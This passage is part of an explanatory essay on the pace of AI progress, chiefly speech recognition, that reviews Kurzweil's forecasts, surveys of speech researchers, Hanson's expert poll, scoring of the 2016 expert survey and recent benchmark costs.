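Each group causes one failure per 1,000 miles, so the car fails three times per 1,000 miles. If engineers have to see a situation before they can fix it, they can remove most of the first group after a few tens of thousands of miles. The second group takes ten times as much driving and the third a hundred times as much, although fixing each group removes the same number of failures. This produces the log-linear pattern seen in many performance records.

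Rare cases are less of an obstacle when a system can work out an answer it has never seen. Almost every chess game soon reaches a position nobody has played before, but a program can search through the possible moves. A self-driving car has no complete set of rules for how to respond to a cyclist, a fallen tree or a police officer's hand signal.

### What the history of speech rules out

Speech recognition on telephone calls improved slowly before 2010 and quickly for several years afterwards, so any explanation of the slow period has to involve something that changed around 2010.

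Moravec's paradox cannot explain the change in speech recognition's rate of progress, because human hearing was just as old in evolutionary terms in 2011 as in 2001. Ease of measurement and required accuracy don't explain it either, since programs could count wrong words throughout and users needed the same accuracy. More data wasn't the reason, because the first successful deep network needed no extra recordings. The method changed, along with the computing power that made it practical to train large networks. The six explanations all omit the possibility that researchers are using a method that cannot go much further while a better one is still too expensive to develop.

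A shortage of recordings held back the older speech recognisers more than the neural networks, which learned more from each hour of speech. In other fields, too, people may blame slow progress on scarce data when a more efficient method would need much less data.

Several of the explanations work better for the conditions that remain difficult. Scarce data fits the high error rates on Emirati Arabic and on impaired speech, where further training on similar voices helped a great deal. Street names spoken on their own are rare cases, and live transcription has to be done in real time.

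Speech recognition's difficulty with background voices is harder to attribute to one cause. Recordings may be scarce, or current methods may be bad at separating speakers, and people may be using an evolved skill that engineers have not reproduced. The dictation test gives results for only one year, so it shows that error rates are high in rooms with background voices, but it can't show whether they are falling slowly.

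### Slow machines and slow adoption

A task can also seem to improve slowly because organisations are slow to adopt systems that already work. The International Institute for Analytics' *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*, an essay from around the end of 2018, treats slow adoption and slow improvement as the same problem. It argues that AI would have conquered the world by then if it had grown exponentially since the 1950s. That does not follow, because an exponential with a long doubling time can remain small for decades.

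Its driving example is mainly about ability. Manuela Veloso, who led machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled that in the mid-1980s everyone thought autonomous vehicles were "just around the corner", and that people still thought so thirty years later. Tesla's doubling time of about 20 months, measured up to 2025, is a more precise example of slow improvement in ability.

The essay's figures on companies measure the adoption of AI, which doesn't depend on how fast the underlying systems improve. In a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, 76% of American executives familiar with AI expected it to transform their companies substantially within three years. A year later, 20% fewer expected this. The essay found no sign of such rapid change and noted that companies had typically needed a decade or more to reorganise around the internet. AI usually takes over particular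 tasks rather than whole jobs, so a company needs many separate projects before its results change much.

Cost can also delay adoption. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, or about $350 for each task it fully completed. Simular, a company that helped develop the benchmark, later reported $15.70 per attempt for its own system, which works out to about $56 per completed task. But that system completed only 28% of the tasks, so an employer would also have to pay someone to check which tasks were complete.

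## How well have forecasts from hardware trends and from plateaus done?

Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would dictate most text by 2009 and would use computers mostly through gestures and speech by 2019. Neither happened on time. Forecasters who expected speech recognition to remain at a plateau did no better. The best-known of them, Robert Fortner, published his argument a year before deep networks broke the old record.

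### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 dictation software would produce most text and be far more accurate than human transcribers. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), a review of his own record, he rated this prediction "partially correct". He conceded that most text was not dictated, but pointed out that large-vocabulary dictation had reached mobile phones in December 2009, and he expected it to become more common.

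Kurzweil's prediction about accuracy came true seven to thirteen years late, at least for telephone calls. Machines matched routine professional transcribers on Switchboard in 2016, and by 2022 the best machine made about half as many errors as the best paid service.

The part about use did not come true even after a long delay. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports that speech researchers were asked in 2021 when people would create most text by speech recognition, and the median answer was 2050. The median was the same for Kurzweil's 2019 prediction. That prediction required two-way conversation as well as gestures, so it would not be met even if swiping on a touchscreen counted as a gesture.

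People still had reasons to type after speech recognition became more accurate. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, a timeline that Moore keeps, lists two studies from the summer of 2016. Speech recognition beat typing in one, but only 3% of iPhone owners in the other were comfortable using Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in public.

Kurzweil did much better on chess. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Computers' chess ratings had risen fairly steadily with computing power for decades, and winning a match does not depend on millions of people changing their habits.

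Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or "essentially correct", meaning only a few years away. Outsiders judged his predictions less favorably. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers judged 172 statements from the book containing these predictions, and a second group judged them separately. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of a similar, later assessment.

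| Predictions for | Judge | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's remaining verdicts were "partially correct", and the other judges' were "cannot decide". Much of the gap comes from how each judge read the predictions. Kurzweil scored "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to refute. But many were specific and far from obvious in 1999, so even 30% is better than guessing would have achieved.

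A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's software predictions had generally held up better than those about hardware and biology. Carbon nanotube chips, for example, were still far off in 2020, while live captions and translation apps had recently started to work. The commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted that captions and translation would work by extrapolating from the progress of speech recognisers.

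### Five surveys of speech researchers

Kurzweil was an outsider to most of the fields he wrote about, though not to speech recognition. Specialists' forecasts are a useful comparison. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, Roger Moore, later joined by Ricard Marxer, surveyed people attending a leading speech recognition workshop. Respondents read a list of statements about the future and gave the year in which they thought each would become true, or answered "never". Twelve statements were the same in every survey, so the answers to them can be compared over time.

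The table gives the share of "never" answers to those twelve statements and the median dates for two of them. One is that more than half of new PCs would have dictation software at purchase or soon after. The other is that speech recognition would be as accurate as an average human transcriber.

| Survey | Respondents | "Never" | Dictation on most new PCs | Accuracy of an average transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
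| 1997 | 81 | 17% | 2000 | 2020 |
| 2003 | 105 | 22% | 2010 | 2030 |
| 2009 | 127 | 28% | 2015 | 2035 |
| 2015 | 61 | 17% | 2016 | 2030 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2% | 2020 | 2030 |

If a forecast is on track, its date stays the same and the wait gets a year shorter every year. In the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, both dates moved 15 years later, so the expected wait grew by three years. Computing became about 100 times cheaper in the first half of that period, yet the people who built speech recognisers did not think it had brought either goal closer. Anyone who had based the 1997 dates on the hardware trend should have concluded that cheaper computing was not improving dictation as fast as expected.

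A receding date does not mean that nothing improved, however. Suppose an error rate e halves every four years, roughly as it did on telephone calls in the late 1990s, and forecasters extend its current slope in a straight line to zero. The error rate is falling by e × ln 2 / 4 a year, so they expect to wait

e / (e × ln 2 / 4) = 4 / ln 2 ≈ 5.8 years

The e cancels out, so perfect transcription always seems 5.8 years away, however low the error rate has become.

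The respondents may not have extrapolated anything. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) found that in both surveys the most common answers were about ten years in the future. In 1997, one person answered every statement with "in 10 years" and added that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for another 25. The organisers thought the 1997 results were so negative that they might put off funders, and did not publish them until 2005.

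The 1997 forecast of when machines would match human accuracy now looks like the best of the five. If Microsoft's 2016 result counts as success, the 1997 median of 2020 was four years too late and the 2009 median of 2035 was 19 years too late. Researchers started with a nearly correct answer and abandoned it as progress disappointed them. But the 2021 respondents evidently did not think machines had already succeeded, since their median was 2030. They may have been thinking of harder recordings than Switchboard.

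The dictation forecast was about whether the software would be available, and in 2021 the median respondent thought it had come true a year earlier. At the 1997 workshop, many people firmly believed that most PCs would get dictation software but wondered how many owners would use it, which is where Kurzweil's prediction was wrong.

About half of the "never" answers in 2009 were to two statements that were hardly serious forecasts: that there would be no more need for speech research, and that hoarseness from talking to machines would become a leading cause of absence from work. Without these two, the share of "never" answers still rose and then fell, from about 8% in 1997 to 13% in 2003 and 17% in 2009, then to 8% in 2015 and less than 1% in 2021. Moore and Marxer suggest that Siri and deep learning explain the change of mood by 2015.

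Moore and Marxer describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism. That is true of the "never" answers, but the median wait across the twelve statements fell only from ten years in 2015 to nine in 2021. The 2021 survey had just 21 respondents, which they had found surprisingly hard to get, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

### Forecasts that progress would stay slow

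Fortner made the opposite mistake from Kurzweil. Within seven years of his essay, the best error rate on Switchboard had fallen to about a quarter of the level where he thought it had plateaued.

Many specialists were just as pessimistic. In the 2009 survey, 56% said that people would never create most text by speech recognition. That may yet prove right, but some respondents were wrong about their own methods. In the same survey, 29% said that most recognisers would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and 35% said the same of n-gram language models, down from 41% and 47% in 2003. By January 2020, a recogniser without a hidden Markov model held the Switchboard record, and in 2021 nobody answered "never" for either method. Researchers who expected to keep the same methods had good reason to expect slow progress.

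Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher until 1993, started an informal poll in 2012. He asked people with about twenty years in a subfield of AI what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that he and a few colleagues at a conference on probability in AI estimated 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the remaining 90–95% would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded more loosely that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

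He kept adding answers until 2017. They ranged from under 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to past the human level for constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules). Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20% in 2013. Peter Norvig agreed the next year, and said speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years.

More experts reported acceleration as deep learning spread. In AI Impacts' table for its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), nobody who answered in 2012 or 2013 reported acceleration, while four who answered between 2014 and 2016 did. Henry Kautz, for instance, said in 2016 that work on language had covered only 10% of the distance but had noticeably sped up in the previous five years.

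The extrapolation has failed badly for language. Cardie's 20% implied another 80 years of work, but twelve years later GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. That profile is not a complete test of language, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test. The slow estimates for robotics look better so far. Aaron Dollar estimated in 2014 that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance in twenty years, and robots in 2026 still had trouble with ordinary housework.

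The poll was also a weak basis for a forecast of AI as a whole. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* points out that the sample was small and that Hanson collected the answers in conversation, where people may have drifted towards his view. By contrast, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in a larger survey in 2016, 67% of machine learning researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% in the first half. Their median career was only six years, so most were comparing the deep learning boom with the years just before it, whereas Hanson's respondents looked back over two decades.

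### Did machines reach the transcription milestone?

The 2016 survey, which AI Impacts ran with outside researchers, also asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, including transcribing speech as well as people do. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them by 2026.

Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts that had come due by early 2023 and gave them a Brier score. This is the average of

(p − o)²

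where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he reports a score of 0.21 for the median forecasts. They would have scored 0.26 if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. The experts therefore had no strong bias in either direction, but they did only slightly better than someone who always answered 50%. Levermore also had to use his own judgement on whether some milestones had been reached.

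Transcription was one of the disputed milestones. A commenter on Levermore's scoring, who had begun a similar project, agreed that the experts were well calibrated but planned to count transcription as not reached.

How speech recognisers compare with people depends on the recordings. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) cites results for Baidu's Deep Speech 2, a recogniser from 2015. It had a lower error rate than people on read business news (3.1% compared with 5.0%) but a higher one on noisy speech (21.6% compared with 11.8%). Noise was still a problem in July 2026, when *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) measured error rates of 12.5% to 19.5% on speech with background noise for the ten best systems it tested, but only 2.6% to 4.0% on speech with music. People might find some of the noisy recordings hard too.

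*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) compared machines with nine listeners on clips made deliberately difficult with overlapping voices and heavy noise. People did much better than the machines but got only 52% right on average, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of human performance as "near-perfect". It is safe to say that machines have reached the milestone for clear English, but doubtful that they have for noisy conversation.

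Two forecasters extrapolated rapid recent progress and set nearer dates for speech recognition. Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said in January 2016 that machines would come close to human parity within three years. That forecast, which needed success on only one test, was right. Microsoft claimed parity that October. But Huang had also said, a month before, that computers would understand people perfectly in less than five years, which was too optimistic. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2017 machines would beat the average person on most recognised speech benchmarks, for example seven out of ten. He later scored this forecast as false.

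### Which extrapolations did better?

Of these forecasts, short-term extrapolations of measured performance have the best record, though they have both overestimated and underestimated progress. An exponential curve drawn through the 2011 and 2017 Switchboard results gave too low an error rate for 2021. Extrapolating the seven-month doubling time from METR's 2025 paper gave too short a time horizon for early 2026. Both forecasts correctly predicted improvement and were useful for a year or two. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data did worse, because new models passed its ceiling almost immediately.

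Forecasts of human-like abilities based directly on cheaper computing did worse on timing than these short extrapolations, but often got the direction right. Kurzweil's forecasts of transcription accuracy were seven to thirteen years too early, while those of the specialists of 2009 were up to 19 years too late. Hardware trends can't be used to predict whether people want to talk to their computers in an office, and the sceptics have so far been right about how people would use speech recognition.

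Forecasts of a plateau failed when researchers changed their method, which a flat curve gives no warning of.

These comparisons rest on about a dozen forecasts, most about speech, and the forecasts are not independent. Fortner's essay, the 2009 survey and the first answers to Hanson's poll all date from the few years before deep learning changed the field. They missed largely the same event, so they are closer to one failed prediction than three. Kurzweil's 147 predictions also overlap, since many assume small, cheap, networked computers.
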